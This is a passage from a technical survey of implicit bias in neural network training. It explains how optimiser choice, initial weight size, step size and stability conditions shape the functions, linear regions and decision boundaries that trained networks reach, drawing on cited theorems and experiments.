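Even when we know which margin an algorithm maximises, we may not know which boundary it finds, because several boundaries can tie for the largest margin. If the only training points are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), with opposite labels, every weight vector (1, b) with b between −1 and 1 has the same max-norm margin. Spectral margins can have similar ties.

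In *Overfitting of Spectral Gradient Descent*, Braun, Hashimoto and Imaizumi (2026) worked out which solution spectral descent (full-batch Muon without momentum) reaches in one such case. They trained a linear classifier on matrices, each containing a signal shared by its class and a "shortcut", a random component specific to that example. Some labels were wrong, and the classifier could use the shortcuts to memorise them.

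The result of spectral descent depends on how the shortcuts are arranged. Suppose each training image has one altered pixel. If all these pixels lie in the same column, the shortcuts add up to a single matrix component, and spectral descent gives it no more strength than a component of the signal. If the pixels are scattered over the image, 100 examples can produce about 100 components, and spectral descent gives each of them full strength.

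Braun and colleagues tested both arrangements with 100 examples, each with a 45% chance of being mislabelled. Spectral descent classified new examples almost perfectly when the shortcuts shared a direction, while gradient descent was close to chance. Gradient descent did substantially better when the shortcuts were scattered.

After one step, spectral descent can fit every training label, including the wrong ones, and still generalise well, but further training can make the classifier worse. The mislabelled examples have lower scores, so their influence on the gradient grows until it balances that of the correctly labelled ones. The two groups' effects on the signal then nearly cancel, while the memorising part of the weights keeps growing. For scattered shortcuts with this experiment's settings, the theorem's leading term gives a relative signal strength of about 0.003 in the limit, compared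 with 1 after the first step. The boundary reached in the limit can therefore be a poor guide to the one a shorter run produces.

### Mirror flow

In mirror flow, the speed at which a weight moves depends on its current value. A convex function R, the mirror potential, sets this dependence:

d∇R(θ)/dt = −∇Loss(θ)

*Implicit Bias of Mirror Flow in Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Jacobs and Montúfar, 2026) compares two kinds of potential for mirror flow. With the hyperbolic entropy, the speed of a weight θ is its gradient multiplied by √(θ² + λ), where λ is a positive constant. Large weights therefore move faster and tend to outgrow small ones. With a potential based on |θ|³, large weights move more slowly, so small ones can catch up.

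In the two-point example, both flows initially move along (2, 1) if the weights start at zero. Under the hyperbolic entropy, the direction then turns towards (1, 0), the solution of coordinate descent. Under the cubic potential, it turns towards (√2, 1), which lies between the solutions of gradient descent and sign descent.

For homogeneous networks with an exponential loss, Jacobs and Montúfar proved that the hyperbolic entropy leads to a KKT point for the sum of absolute weights, and the cubic potential to one for the cube root of the sum of cubed absolute weights. In a network with one hidden layer, let sⱼ be the combined strength of neuron j's incoming and outgoing weights. The hyperbolic entropy then favours a small Σ√sⱼ, and the cubic potential a small Σsⱼ^1.5. One neuron of strength 4 gives 2 under the first formula and 8 under the second, while two neurons of strength 2 give 2.83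 and 5.66. The hyperbolic entropy therefore favours few active neurons, which leaves few places where the decision boundary can bend.

But the preference takes effect only once the weights are large compared with √λ. In the two-point example with λ = 1, the first weight becomes ten times the second only when the score reaches about 103, where the loss is around 10⁻⁴⁵. With λ = 0.0001, the first weight reaches ten times the second at a score of about 1. In a large network, the time needed for the preference to take effect can grow exponentially with the number of weights unless λ is small enough.

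Jacobs and Montúfar also trained VGG-16, a convolutional image classifier, on CIFAR-10. The hyperbolic entropy pushed many first-layer weights close to zero and gave the best validation accuracy. It also let them remove more of the network's weights before accuracy fell. The potentials changed the weights noticeably only when λ was small, as the theory predicts. These experiments measured weights and accuracy, so they don't show how the decision boundary moved.

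### Boundaries learned by gradient descent and Adam

*The Rich and the Simple* (Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues, 2025) gives more direct evidence about boundaries. It uses data in which the positive class forms two clusters, at the upper right and lower right, and the negative class forms one cluster on the left. The best boundary bends around the negative cluster. The network has one hidden layer of ReLU neurons without biases. Its output weights, half positive and half negative, stay fixed during training.

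Gradient descent turns every neuron towards (1, 0) or (−1, 0), so the boundary is the straight line x1 = 0. Under sign descent, both weights of a neuron with a positive output weight grow at the same rate. Depending on its initial weights, the neuron turns towards (1, 1) or (1, −1). The neurons with negative output weights turn towards (−1, 0). With many neurons, the output becomes proportional to

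relu(x1 + x2) + relu(x1 − x2) − 2·relu(−x1)

The network's output is zero along x1 = −|x2|/3, so its boundary bends at the origin. At (−1, 4) the output is 3 − 2 = 1, so the network predicts the positive class, while gradient descent's boundary puts the point on the negative side.

The proof assumes unlimited data and a loss that is linear in the score, so it describes how the neurons turn rather than a margin. Vasudeva and colleagues saw the same two shapes when they trained networks on 5,000 points with the logistic loss, using Adam with momentum. The bent boundary raised test accuracy by only 0.32%, because few points lay between the two boundaries.

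Vasudeva and colleagues then trained one two-layer network with stochastic gradient descent (SGD) and another with Adam on MNIST images with a small patch in the corner, coloured red for zeros and green for ones and twos. When they swapped the colours in the test images, the SGD network was 66.6% accurate and the Adam network was 86% accurate. The SGD network agreed with a linear classifier on 95.5% of test images, and the Adam network on 84%. They take the lower agreement as evidence of a less linear boundary. It could also mean that the Adam network relied less on the patch than the linear classifier did, since the test images had the wrong patch colour.

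Adam also did better than stochastic gradient descent on the hardest groups of examples in several larger tests with misleading features. In one, each image had an MNIST digit above a photograph of a car or truck, and the digit matched the label 95% of the time. When the researchers retrained only the last layer on balanced data, accuracy on the worst group was 84.7% with Adam and 71.0% with stochastic gradient descent, which suggests the optimisers had produced different features in the earlier layers. The researchers caution that a preference for simple features can also help when the test data resemble the training data.

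Tsilivis and colleagues tested whether such differences come from the late growth of margins. They generated labels with a small, sparse network and trained wider networks to reproduce them. More networks generalised well when trained throughout with coordinate descent than with gradient descent. When they used gradient descent until the networks fitted the training data and then switched to coordinate descent, test accuracy hardly improved. Much of coordinate descent's advantage therefore came from the period before the network had fitted its data, a period the margin theorems don't describe.

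## How the size of the initial weights decides whether linear regions move

How far a network's region borders move before it fits its training data depends strongly on the size of its initial weights. If the hidden neurons start with large weights, training can fit the data while hardly moving the borders. If all the weights start small, the neurons' weight vectors can change direction before the neurons have much effect on the output.

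### One neuron with three starting sizes

A single neuron shows the difference. Suppose we train f(x) = v·relu(wx + b) by gradient flow on the squared loss, using one training point, x = 1, with target 1. The weights start at w = s, b = 0 and v = 0, so the region border starts at x = 0.

Gradient flow changes v at a rate proportional to wx + b, and changes w and b at a rate proportional to v. As a result, v² and w² + b² grow by the same amount, so v² − w² − b² stays constant. This constant and the requirement that f(1) = 1 determine the final weights.

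| Starting size s | Final v | Final border | f(0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.10 | x = −0.00005 | 0.00005 |
| 1 | 0.71 | x = −0.17 | 0.15 |
| 0.01 | 0.84 | x = −0.98 | 0.50 |

All three networks fit the point exactly. With s = 10, the output weight only has to reach 0.1, and while it is that small, w and b barely change. With s = 0.01, all three weights have to grow far beyond their initial values, so the vector (w, b) ends up pointing almost exactly along (1, 1), the direction in which the training point pulls it.

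The first row is an example of the kernel regime, also called lazy training, in which the weights move so little that the network's output is nearly a linear function of their changes, and the gradients at the start of training act as fixed features. The last row is an example of the feature-learning regime, in which hidden neurons change direction substantially and region borders move. Large initial weights lead to the kernel regime, and Chizat, Oyallon and Bach showed in 2019 that scaling up a model's output does too, because tiny changes to the weights are then enough to fit the data.

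### Smooth fits in the kernel regime

Jin and Montúfar (2020), in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Mean Squared Error Regression*, worked out which function a wide network learns in the kernel regime. Their network has one hidden layer of n ReLU neurons. The hidden weights start at ordinary size and the output weights at about 1/√n. A hidden weight's gradient is proportional to the output weight that follows it, so for large n the hidden weights and biases hardly change. Training then amounts to adjusting only the output weights, and every border between linear regions stays about where the initial weights put it.

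Among all output weights that fit the data, gradient descent with small steps finds those closest to the starting values, measured by the sum of squared changes. For a network with one input, Jin and Montúfar translated this into a statement about functions. The trained function is within order 1/√n of the function g that fits the data and minimises

∫ (g''(x) − f₀''(x))² / ζ(x) dx

Here f₀ is the network's function before training. The weighting ζ(x) is large where the initial weights place many borders, or borders of neurons with large weights. Strictly, the theorem applies after subtracting a suitable straight line from the data, but it holds approximately without this step.

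The penalty for small weights adds up |f''|, so it is the same for sharp and gradual bends with the same total change of slope. Squaring the second derivative penalizes sharp bends more, which makes the solution smooth. If f₀ is zero and the hidden weights and biases are initialized uniformly over wide enough ranges, ζ is constant and the solution is the natural cubic spline, the curve through the data with the smallest total squared second derivative.

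If the hidden weights and biases are instead Gaussian with standard deviation 1, ζ(x) is proportional to 1/(1 + x²)². Curvature is then penalized 25 times as heavily at x = 2 as at x = 0, so the function bends more near the origin. This preference comes from the border positions set by the initial weights, not from the data.

In the same analysis, the function after t training steps is approximately a smoothing spline, which balances errors on the data against curvature, and the penalty on curvature shrinks in proportion to 1/t. When the network has several inputs, suitable distributions of the initial parameters lead to a polyharmonic spline, which is a linear function plus a sum of terms λⱼ‖x − xⱼ‖³, one for each training point xⱼ.

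### The balance between the layers

Williams, Trager and colleagues (2019), in *Gradient Dynamics of Shallow Univariate ReLU Networks*, had found the link with cubic splines a year earlier. They trained only the output weights on ten points from a square wave, and the fit approached a cubic spline as they added neurons. They also showed that the overall size of the weights isn't the only thing that matters. For each neuron, gradient flow conserves

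δ = v² − w² − b²

as in the one-neuron example. If δ is very negative, the hidden weights are much larger than the output weight and the border hardly moves. If δ is large and positive, the output weight is much larger and the border moves easily. Two networks whose weights have the same total size can therefore be in different regimes.

Williams and colleagues varied δ while fitting a sine curve. When δ was very negative, the fit was smooth. As δ increased, the borders clustered at the training points, and the fit came closer to straight lines joining those points.

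Their explanation for the clusters is that each training point influences a neuron only while the neuron is active on it, so the influence switches on or off when the neuron's border crosses the point. If the network's error at that point is large and has the opposite sign to the errors around it, the switch can reverse the border's direction. Training then pushes the border toward the point from both sides, and it stays there. This can't happen in the kernel regime because the borders don't move far enough to reach the training points.

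*Shallow Univariate ReLu Networks as Splines* (2020) also reports that, with initial weights of intermediate size, borders concentrated near the data and the final fit was close to joining the points with straight lines.

### Neurons that turn before they grow

*Gradient Descent Quantizes ReLU Network Features* (Maennel, Bousquet and Gelly, 2018) analyses what happens in a network with one hidden layer when all the weights start close to zero. The analysis allows any number of inputs and treats each bias as the weight on an extra input that always equals 1.

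Each training point xₖ splits the space of possible hidden weight vectors w into two halves. A neuron is active on xₖ if its weight vector is in the half where w·xₖ is positive, and inactive if it is in the other half. K training points divide the space into sectors, and all neurons in a sector are active on the same training points.

Near the start the network's output is almost zero, so the errors are almost equal to the targets yₖ. With the squared loss, a neuron with hidden weights w and output weight v then follows

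dw/dt = v·d and dv/dt = w·d, where d = Σ yₖxₖ over the points on which the neuron is active

The vector d is the same for every neuron in the sector. Each neuron turns towards d if its output weight is positive and away from d if it is negative. If a neuron crosses into another sector, its set of active points changes, and so does d.

A neuron with a positive output weight can stop turning when it points along the d of its own sector, or get stuck on the edge between two sectors that push it in opposite directions. Some neurons stop because they become inactive on every training point. Because there are finitely many sectors, the neurons that remain active collect at finitely many directions, which depend on the data and not on the number of neurons.

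All this happens before the loss changes much, because a neuron's size and direction change on different timescales. If v and w start at the same size λ, how fast the neuron turns doesn't depend on λ. Its size grows exponentially, at a rate of about |d| once it has aligned, so it reaches size 1 after a time of about log(1/λ)/|d|. Reducing λ from a thousandth to a millionth doubles this time, from about 6.9/|d| to 13.8/|d|, but doesn't change the time the neuron takes to turn. If λ is small enough, the neurons finish turning while the network's output is still tiny.

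The loss then falls as the aligned neurons become large enough to affect the network's output. Those with the largest |d| grow first, and the others follow while the errors change. Maennel and colleagues conclude that as λ goes to zero, gradient flow leads to one of a finite set of functions fixed by the training data, however wide the network is. A network that starts empty and gains one neuron at a time can produce the same functions. For K training points on a line, such a function has at most 2K + 1 kinks. Maennel and colleagues give the final steps of the argument informally, which they call a "physicist's proof".

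### The five-point experiment

Maennel and colleagues trained a network with 200 hidden neurons on the points x = −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, with target values 1, 0, 1, 0 and 1. The network could produce 200 kinks, but with small initial weights it usually joined the points with straight lines, which takes only three kinks, at −1, 0 and 1.

They then multiplied the same random starting values by a factor λ. For λ up to 0.1, the pieces of the function between the points looked straight. From 0.2 to 0.8 they no longer did, and with large initial weights the function between the points looked arbitrary.

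Jin and Montúfar's formula may explain why large weights did not produce a neat cubic spline here. It penalises the curvature of the difference between the trained function and the initial one. Multiplying all the weights by λ multiplies the initial output by λ². A large λ therefore gives a large, irregular initial function, and training in the kernel regime adds only a smooth correction to it.

If the initial function were zero, the kernel regime with uniform initial weights would give approximately the natural cubic spline. Suppose we use the fits as classifiers that predict the positive class wherever the output exceeds 0.5. The two regimes then put the decision boundary in different places:

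| Fit | f(1.5) | Decision boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Straight lines | 0.50 | x = ±0.50 and ±1.50 |
| Natural cubic spline | 0.23 | x = ±0.54 and ±1.70 |

The difference is largest in the outer intervals, where the spline stays low for longer before rising to the end point. At x = 1.6, the two classifiers predict opposite classes.

In another experiment, Maennel and colleagues drew training points from a W-shaped function and fitted them with 50 neurons. The kinks gathered at the turning points of the W, not at every training point. So the number of kinks depended more on the shape of the function than on the number of training points.

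Another test of the idea, on MNIST, used a greedy procedure that adds whichever neuron reduces the loss most and then trains the enlarged network. Its test accuracy was close to that of ordinary gradient descent on the full network with large training sets but clearly lower with small ones, so this idealised procedure leaves out something that helps ordinary training.

### Alignment with weights of finite size

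Maennel and colleagues analyze the limit as λ goes to zero, and they give no upper bound on how long alignment takes when λ is small but nonzero. Such a bound matters because the neurons have limited time to turn before they grow. Min, Mallada and Vidal (2024) proved in *Early Neuron Alignment in Two-layer ReLU Networks with Small Initialization* that alignment finishes in time for one kind of classification data.

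The analysis assumes that any two training inputs have a positive inner product if their labels match and a negative one if their labels differ. Images with non-negative pixel values violate this assumption unless they are first shifted, for example by subtracting an average image. The separation μ is the smallest absolute value of the cosine of the angle between any two inputs. The network has one hidden layer and no biases, and each output weight starts with an absolute value equal to the norm of its neuron's hidden weight vector.

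Within a time of order log n/√μ, where n is the number of examples, every neuron with a positive output weight is active on either exactly the positive examples or none at all. Every neuron with a negative output weight is active on either exactly the negative examples or none at all. Both groups stay this way for the rest of training. If each group has at least one active neuron, the loss falls towards zero at a rate of 1/t, and a few directions come to dominate the hidden weight matrix.

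The borders of all the surviving neurons therefore pass between the two classes. In the one-dimensional regression experiments, borders instead settled on the training points. Small initial weights allow borders to move, but where they go depends on the data and the task.

The proof requires extremely small initial weights, of order e^(−(n/√μ)·log n)/√h for h hidden neurons. For 100 examples with μ = 0.25, the exponential factor is about 10⁻⁴⁰⁰ if we ignore the constants, which is too small to store as an ordinary floating-point number. Min and colleagues' experiments on MNIST with small Gaussian initial weights agreed with the theory, so alignment doesn't seem to need weights as small as the proof requires.

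### When aligned neurons can't fit the data

Alignment reduces the number of directions available to the network and may leave too few to fit the data. Maennel and colleagues noticed that this happens in their theory when all the inputs lie within distance 1 of the origin and all the targets are positive. Active neurons can then collect at only one direction, in which they are active on every training point. This makes the network linear over the data, so it can't fit targets that don't lie on a straight line or plane.

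A similar difficulty arises with the five points. Suppose again that v and w start at the same small size. At first, only the three points with target 1 affect the neurons, and they push against any neuron that is active on them and has a negative output weight. Some of these neurons become inactive on all five points and stop learning. Others get stuck with their borders at x = −2 or x = 2, where they remain active on the other points but shrink. Only neurons with positive output weights grow in this phase, and a sum of such neurons can only bend upwards. But the targets at −1, 0 and 1 are 0, 1 and 0, and fitting them requires a downward bend at 0, so the network can't fit the data unless some neurons with negative output weights grow later.

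Even so, the network with λ = 0.1 joined all five points. Maennel and colleagues explain that with realistic small weights, the first phase is short enough to leave some small neurons in every sector, and these can grow later, when the errors have changed. Straight-line fits of this kind may therefore need initial weights that are small but not too small.

*Early alignment in two-layer networks training is a two-edged sword* (Boursier and Flammarion, 2024) proves that alignment can make training fail even when the network has more than enough neurons to fit the data. In the paper's example, the inputs are two-dimensional and the network stops at a simpler function that doesn't fit all the training points. Part of the proof shows that the network's output stays close to that of one neuron, relu(β·x). Adding neurons doesn't help, because the new ones align in the same way.

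Alignment can prevent a network with small initial weights from ever classifying every training example correctly, which limits how far the margin theorems apply to such networks.

### Few regions after a start in the kernel regime

When a network fits its data in the kernel regime with the squared loss, the borders of its linear regions stay roughly where they started. With the logistic loss, the weights keep growing, which can eventually take the network out of the kernel regime.

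Safran, Vardi and Lee (2022), in *On the Effective Number of Linear Regions in Shallow Univariate ReLU Networks*, proved a bound on the number of linear regions for networks with one input and one hidden layer. The labels are the signs of the output of another such network with r neurons, so the label changes at most r times along the input axis. The trained network can be much wider. With high probability, gradient flow trains it to classify all the training examples correctly, and the direction of its weights approaches that of a network with at most 32r + 67 linear regions.

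The theorem makes these assumptions:

- The loss is exponential or logistic, and training follows gradient flow.
- The inputs come from a bounded interval, and their probability density has an upper limit.
- The width is at least a large constant times log(r)/ρ, where ρ is the length of the shortest interval on which the label stays the same. The constant depends on the range of the inputs and the allowed probability of failure.
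- The hidden weights start very large, with a standard deviation that grows at least as fast as the square of the number of examples. The output weights start very small.

Because the hidden weights are large, the borders barely move while the output weights fit the labels. Once the average loss falls below 1/n, where n is the number of training examples, the network classifies every example correctly, and the theorem of Lyu and Li and of Ji and Telgarsky applies. The direction of the weights then approaches that of a KKT point.

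The KKT conditions explain why wide networks end with few regions. For neuron j, they require

wⱼ = vⱼ Σ λᵢyᵢxᵢ and bⱼ = vⱼ Σ λᵢyᵢ

where both sums run over the examples on which the neuron is active, leaving aside examples exactly on its border. The border is at −bⱼ/wⱼ, and vⱼ cancels from this ratio. Neurons that are active on the same examples therefore share a border, even if there are thousands of them. Safran and colleagues go further and show that there can be only a constant number of borders along any run of examples with the same label.

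For r = 2 the bound is 131 regions, whether the network has ten thousand neurons or a million. The bound is loose, since two regions can be enough for two label changes, and Safran and colleagues say they chose a simple proof over better constants. The bound still constrains the decision boundary, because a function with few regions can't change sign many times between the examples. Reaching a test error of ε takes on the order of r·log(1/ε)/ε examples, apart from a term for the probability of failure, and this number doesn't depend on the width.

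The bound on the number of regions holds for any initial weights, as long as the average loss falls below 1/n at some point. The theorem assumes large hidden weights only to guarantee that this happens. But the bound describes the limit of infinite training, and the theorem gives no estimate of how long the surplus borders take to disappear. For linear classifiers, the direction of the weights converges only logarithmically, so a network whose training ends soon after it fits its data could still have many more regions than the bound allows.

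Extra neurons help in the first stage. Safran and colleagues constructed a case in which a network with exactly r neurons has at least a 1/4 probability of keeping an expected loss above 1/16 on new data, however many examples it is trained on. With their Gaussian initial weights, avoiding this kind of failure requires at least about 1.3r neurons.

### Deep networks and ordinary training

These results on alignment and the number of regions are for networks with one hidden layer. Maennel and colleagues saw deep networks produce the same straight-line fit on the five points, but they analysed only the shallow case. In their 2025 work on deep ReLU networks, Patel and Montúfar write that the regions don't change significantly in the kernel regime. They write that in the feature-learning regime the regions move a great deal and sometimes end up few in number. The studies they cite for this are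 mainly of shallow networks.

The evidence that ordinary training involves feature learning is indirect but fairly consistent. Williams and colleagues point out that the filters of large networks move far from their initial values, even though these networks have many more parameters than they need. Humayun and colleagues saw regions migrate in deep networks, which could not happen if the borders stayed near their starting positions. The optimisers that Vasudeva and colleagues compared in 2025 also seemed to produce different features in the earlier layers, and this would be hard to explain if the weights in those layers had barely changed.

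Hanin and Rolnick's steady region counts don't contradict this, since borders can move a long way without changing the number of regions. But most of the direct observations of borders come from fairly small image classifiers, some of which were trained for far longer than usual. These observations show that borders can move in deep networks, but not that the neurons first align with a few directions, as they do in the theory of shallow networks.

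## How step size and gradient noise exclude some solutions

Gradient flow can converge to any minimum of the loss, but gradient descent takes steps of finite size, so it can't stay near a minimum where the loss curves too sharply. As a result, gradient descent can't settle on some functions that fit the training data perfectly, whatever the initial weights.

### The stability condition

Near a minimum at θ = 0, a loss with a single weight is approximately ½λθ², where λ is its curvature. The gradient is λθ, so a step of size η replaces θ by θ − ηλθ = (1 − ηλ)θ. The weight stays near the minimum only if 1 − ηλ lies between −1 and 1, which means

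λ ≤ 2/η

With η = 0.1, the limit is 20. If λ = 15, each step multiplies θ by −0.5, so the weight lands on the other side of the minimum, half as far away. If λ = 25, each step multiplies θ by −1.5, so the weight gets further from the minimum with every step.

With many weights, the curvature depends on the direction. The largest curvature, called the sharpness, is the largest eigenvalue of the loss's second-derivative matrix, and the condition becomes sharpness ≤ 2/η.

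The one-neuron example shows how this can override the effect of the initial weights. In that example, f(x) = v·relu(wx + b) was trained to fit a single point, x = 1 with target 1, and the initial size of the weights determined where the region border ended up. For the loss ½(f(1) − 1)², the sharpness at a perfect fit is 2v² + (w + b)².

| Starting size | Final border under gradient flow | Sharpness | Largest stable step size |
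|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | x = −0.00005 | 100 | 0.02 |
| 1 | x = −0.17 | 3.0 | 0.67 |
| 0.01 | x = −0.98 | 2.8 | 0.71 |

Gradient descent with a step size of 0.1 can't settle at the solution in the first row, but it can settle at the other two.

### The edge of stability

In neural networks, the sharpness usually rises during training until it reaches 2/η, so a step size that is small enough at the start usually doesn't stay small enough. *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (2021) shows that in full-batch training, the sharpness then hovers near 2/η. The loss oscillates without diverging and continues to fall over longer periods, a state called the edge of stability. When the step size was lowered, the sharpness immediately began to rise again and stopped at the new, higher limit.

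*Edge of Stability Selectively Shapes Learning Across the Data Distribution* (Kwag, Ganesh and colleagues, 2026) attributes the lack of divergence to self-stabilisation, a mechanism Damian, Nichani and Lee had described. Once the sharpness exceeds 2/η, the weights swing back and forth along the steepest direction. As the swings grow, terms that the quadratic approximation leaves out push the weights towards flatter parts of the loss.

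A neuron without a bias, v·relu(wx), shows the effect. Suppose it must fit the target 1 at x = 1, and its current error is e = vw − 1. Gradient flow keeps v² − w² constant, but a gradient descent step of size η multiplies it by 1 − η²e². Large errors therefore make the two weights more equal in size. At a perfect fit, the sharpness is v² + w², which is smallest when the weights are equal.

With η = 0.4, the sharpness limit is 5. If we start at v = 0.4 and w = 2.6, close to a minimum with sharpness 6.9, the first five outputs are 1.04, 0.93, 1.12, 0.78 and 1.38, each further from the target than the one before. After about a dozen steps, the neuron settles near v = 0.69 and w = 1.46, where the sharpness is 2.6.

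Deep networks usually end much closer to the limit than this. *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) constructs a simple function on which gradient descent ends with a sharpness just below 2/η, and proves why this happens for a large set of starting points.

### Large steps limit the bends among the data

Sharpness is a property of the weights, and the decision boundary depends on the function. Mulayoff, Michaeli and Soudry (2021), in *The Implicit Bias of Minima Stability*, connected the two for networks with one input and one hidden layer, trained with the squared loss. They proved that if gradient descent can settle at a perfect fit f, and no region border lies exactly on a training point, then

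∫ |f''(x)| g(x) dx ≤ 1/η − ½

Without g, the left side would be the total change of slope, which measures the smallest weights needed to build f. The weighting function g depends only on the training inputs. For the points on one side of x, P is their share of the data, D is their average distance from x and m is their average position. The value of g(x) is the smaller of P²·D·√(1 + m²) for the points to the left and the same quantity for the points to the right. It is zero outside the range of the data.

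The formula comes from the average gradient of the network's output over the training points. At a perfect fit, the sharpness is at least the squared length of this average. The output bias adds 1 to the squared length, because raising the bias raises every output equally. A neuron v·relu(wx + b) that is active to the right of its border adds

P²w²D² + P²v²(1 + m²) ≥ 2|v||w| · P²D√(1 + m²)

where P, D and m now describe the points on which it is active. The inequality is the same balancing step as in the minimum-weight calculation, and |v||w| is the neuron's slope change. Summing over the neurons gives a sharpness of at least 1 + 2∫|f''|g, and combining this with the limit 2/η gives the theorem.

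Many sets of weights can implement the same function, and they can differ in sharpness. The bound applies to the flattest of these, so it excludes a function only if no choice of weights would make that function stable.

When many training points are spread evenly between −1 and 1, the weight g falls steeply towards both ends. The last column gives the largest single change of slope that the bound allows when η = 0.1.

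| Position of the bend | Share of data on the smaller side | g | Largest slope change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.14 | 68 |
| ±0.5 | 25% | 0.020 | 486 |
| ±0.9 | 5% | 0.00017 | about 55,000 |
| beyond ±1 | 0% | 0 | no limit |

Whether the bound excludes an island in the decision boundary depends on the step size and the island's position. Suppose a network uses the squared loss to fit 100 evenly spaced points, one labelled 1 and the rest −1. Its output has to rise from −1 to 1 and fall back to −1 in the gaps on either side of the point labelled 1, which takes a total slope change of about 400. If that point is near the middle of the data, the weighted total is about 55, and the bound excludes the island for any step size above about 0.018. If the point is at x = 0.9, the weighted total is only about 0.07, and the bound excludes the island only for step sizes above about 1.7.

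Mulayoff and colleagues also trained a network to near a minimum and then tripled the step size. The loss jumped, and training ended at a different minimum whose function was smoother, especially where g was large.

The smoothest fits tend to have their borders on training points, a case the theorem doesn't cover. A second theorem covers it with an extra term, which is small if the network has few more neurons than the function needs. Both theorems prove that training can't settle at an unstable fit, but neither proves that it will reach a stable one.

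### The logistic loss permits flat solutions that overfit

With the squared loss, each example contributes the same curvature however well the network fits it. With the logistic loss, the curvature at a score u is approximately e^(−u) when u is large. It is 0.20 at a score of 1 and about 0.00005 at a score of 10, so a network can flatten its loss just by increasing its scores.

Qiao and Wang (2025), in *Does Flatness imply Generalization for Logistic Loss in Univariate Two-Layer ReLU Network?*, proved that a network with large enough scores can meet the stability condition however the training points are labeled. They took n evenly spaced points with arbitrary labels and constructed a network that gives every point a score of γ for its label. Its sharpness is at most a constant times (n²γ + 1)e^(−γ), which goes to zero as γ grows. For 100 points and γ = 30, the expression is about 3 × 10⁻⁸.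 If some of the labels are wrong, the network has an island of wrong predictions around each mislabeled point, yet it is still stable at every ordinary step size.

Stability still restricts the function where its predictions on the data are uncertain. Qiao and Wang proved a bound on the weighted change of slope there, similar to the one Mulayoff and colleagues proved, that weakens as the predictions become more confident. Qiao and Wang also showed that networks with bounded weights can't overfit in this setting, so weight decay can exclude the confident islands that stability permits.

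The stability condition is limited in what it can explain about classifiers, because the scores of a network that fits its data keep growing under the logistic loss. Any restriction on the boundary must therefore take effect before the network becomes confident, or come from the path that training follows.

### Neural shattering

When a network has several inputs, a neuron's border can cut off a small part of the data in many directions. *The Implicit Bias of Minima Stability in Multivariate Shallow ReLU Networks* (2023) extends the slope-change bound to these networks when they fit the data perfectly, and shows that some functions fail the stability condition at every positive step size.

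Liang, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Minima of ReLU Neural Networks Suffer from the Curse of Dimensionality*, removed the assumption of a perfect fit. For a stable network with one hidden layer, they proved that

Σₖ |vₖ|‖wₖ‖ gₖ ≤ 1/η − ½ + (R + 1)√(2·loss)

where vₖ and wₖ are the output weight and input weights of neuron k, gₖ is the weight for its border, and R is the largest length of an input. As before, gₖ contains the square of the share of examples on one side of the border. If a neuron is active on 1% of the examples, this factor is 2,500 times smaller than for a neuron active on half of them, and the average distance of those examples from the border is usually smaller too. The neuron can therefore have very large weights without making the loss sharp.

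In one dimension, such places exist only at the two ends of the data. In a d-dimensional ball, the number of separate caps that fit near the surface grows exponentially with d, and a different neuron can cut off each one. Liang and colleagues call this neural shattering, because the neurons' borders break the dataset into small pieces.

Stable networks provably generalise as the number of examples n grows. But for inputs spread uniformly over a d-dimensional ball, the worst-case gap between training and test error shrinks no faster than n^(−2/(d+1)). When d = 100, halving a gap that shrinks at this rate takes about 10¹⁵ times as many examples. For networks with small weights, the known bound on the gap shrinks as n^(−1/4), so halving the bound takes 16 times as many.

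One experiment used a network with 2,048 hidden neurons and 512 training examples with ten inputs each. The targets were a linear function plus noise with variance 1. With a step size of 0.9, the sharpness oscillated around 2.2, which is 2 divided by the step size. Each neuron was active on at most about 10% of the examples, and the mean squared error was about 1.105. A network that memorises the noise has a mean squared error of about 1 relative to the true function, so this result fits the paper's conclusion that the network had overfitted. With a step size of 0.01 and weight decay, the neurons were active on much more of the data and the error was about 0.055. Since the two runs differ in both step size and weight decay, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of either.

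### Which data prevent shattering

Whether stability restrains a network therefore depends on how easily a flat border can separate a few examples from the rest. *Generalization Below the Edge of Stability* (Liang, Cloninger and colleagues, 2025) measures this with half-space depth. A point's depth is the smallest share of the data that any hyperplane through it leaves on one side. If a neuron's border passes through a point of depth 0.2, at least 20% of the data lie on each side of the border, so gₖ can't be very small. Stability thus limits the bends among deep points, but neurons can still memorise shallow ones.

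Data on the surface of a sphere are the extreme case. A hyperplane can cut off any one example from all the others, so a network can use a separate neuron for each. Liang and colleagues proved that for n different examples on a sphere of radius 1, with labels of size at most D, some network with at most n hidden neurons fits every label with a sharpness of at most

1 + (D² + 2)/n

For 1,000 examples with labels of 1 and −1, this is 1.003, so the solution is stable for step sizes up to about 1.99, even if the labels are random. In the one-dimensional example, by contrast, a step size above 0.018 excluded a single island in the middle of the data.

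Data with a simpler structure can prevent this. If the examples lie on a line, every hyperplane that crosses the line meets it at one point, in any number of dimensions. A neuron therefore acts on the data as it would in a network with one input, and can isolate a few examples only at the ends of the line. For data on a mixture of m-dimensional balls, Liang and colleagues proved a bound on the generalisation gap that shrinks as n^(−1/(2m+4)), where the exponent depends on m and not on the number of inputs.

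One experiment compared two datasets of 50 inputs with noisy labels. When the inputs lay on a sphere, most neurons in the trained network were active on less than 10% of the examples, and the network's error against the true function was 1.02, about the variance of the noise. When the inputs lay on a union of 20 lines, many neurons were active on 10% to 40% of the examples, and the error was 0.07.

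Real images don't lie exactly on lines or planes, but when Liang and colleagues used 30,000 MNIST images as inputs, the network still resisted fitting the noise for tens of thousands of steps. It quickly fitted random Gaussian inputs with labels from the same true function. The errors on MNIST were larger for images with low half-space depth. Their theory covers only networks with one hidden layer and the squared loss, and they leave deeper networks to later work.

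### Counting regions with the same predicted class

Bounds on slope changes apply to bends in the network's function, but many bends don't affect the predicted class. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) measured the decision boundary more directly in *Understanding Nonlinear Implicit Bias via Region Counts in Input Space*. They drew a straight segment between two random training images and counted the connected stretches on which the network predicts one class. If the predictions along the segment are cat, dog, cat, the count is three. A single stretch can cross many linear regions. Somepalli and colleagues had used a similar count on planes.

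The researchers estimated each count from 200 equally spaced points on the segment and averaged over 100 segments. They trained ResNet18, EfficientNetB0 and SENet18 on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs with every combination of:

- an initial step size of 0.1, 0.01 or 0.001;
- a batch size of 256, 512 or 1,024;
- a weight decay of 10⁻⁵, 10⁻⁶ or 10⁻⁷.

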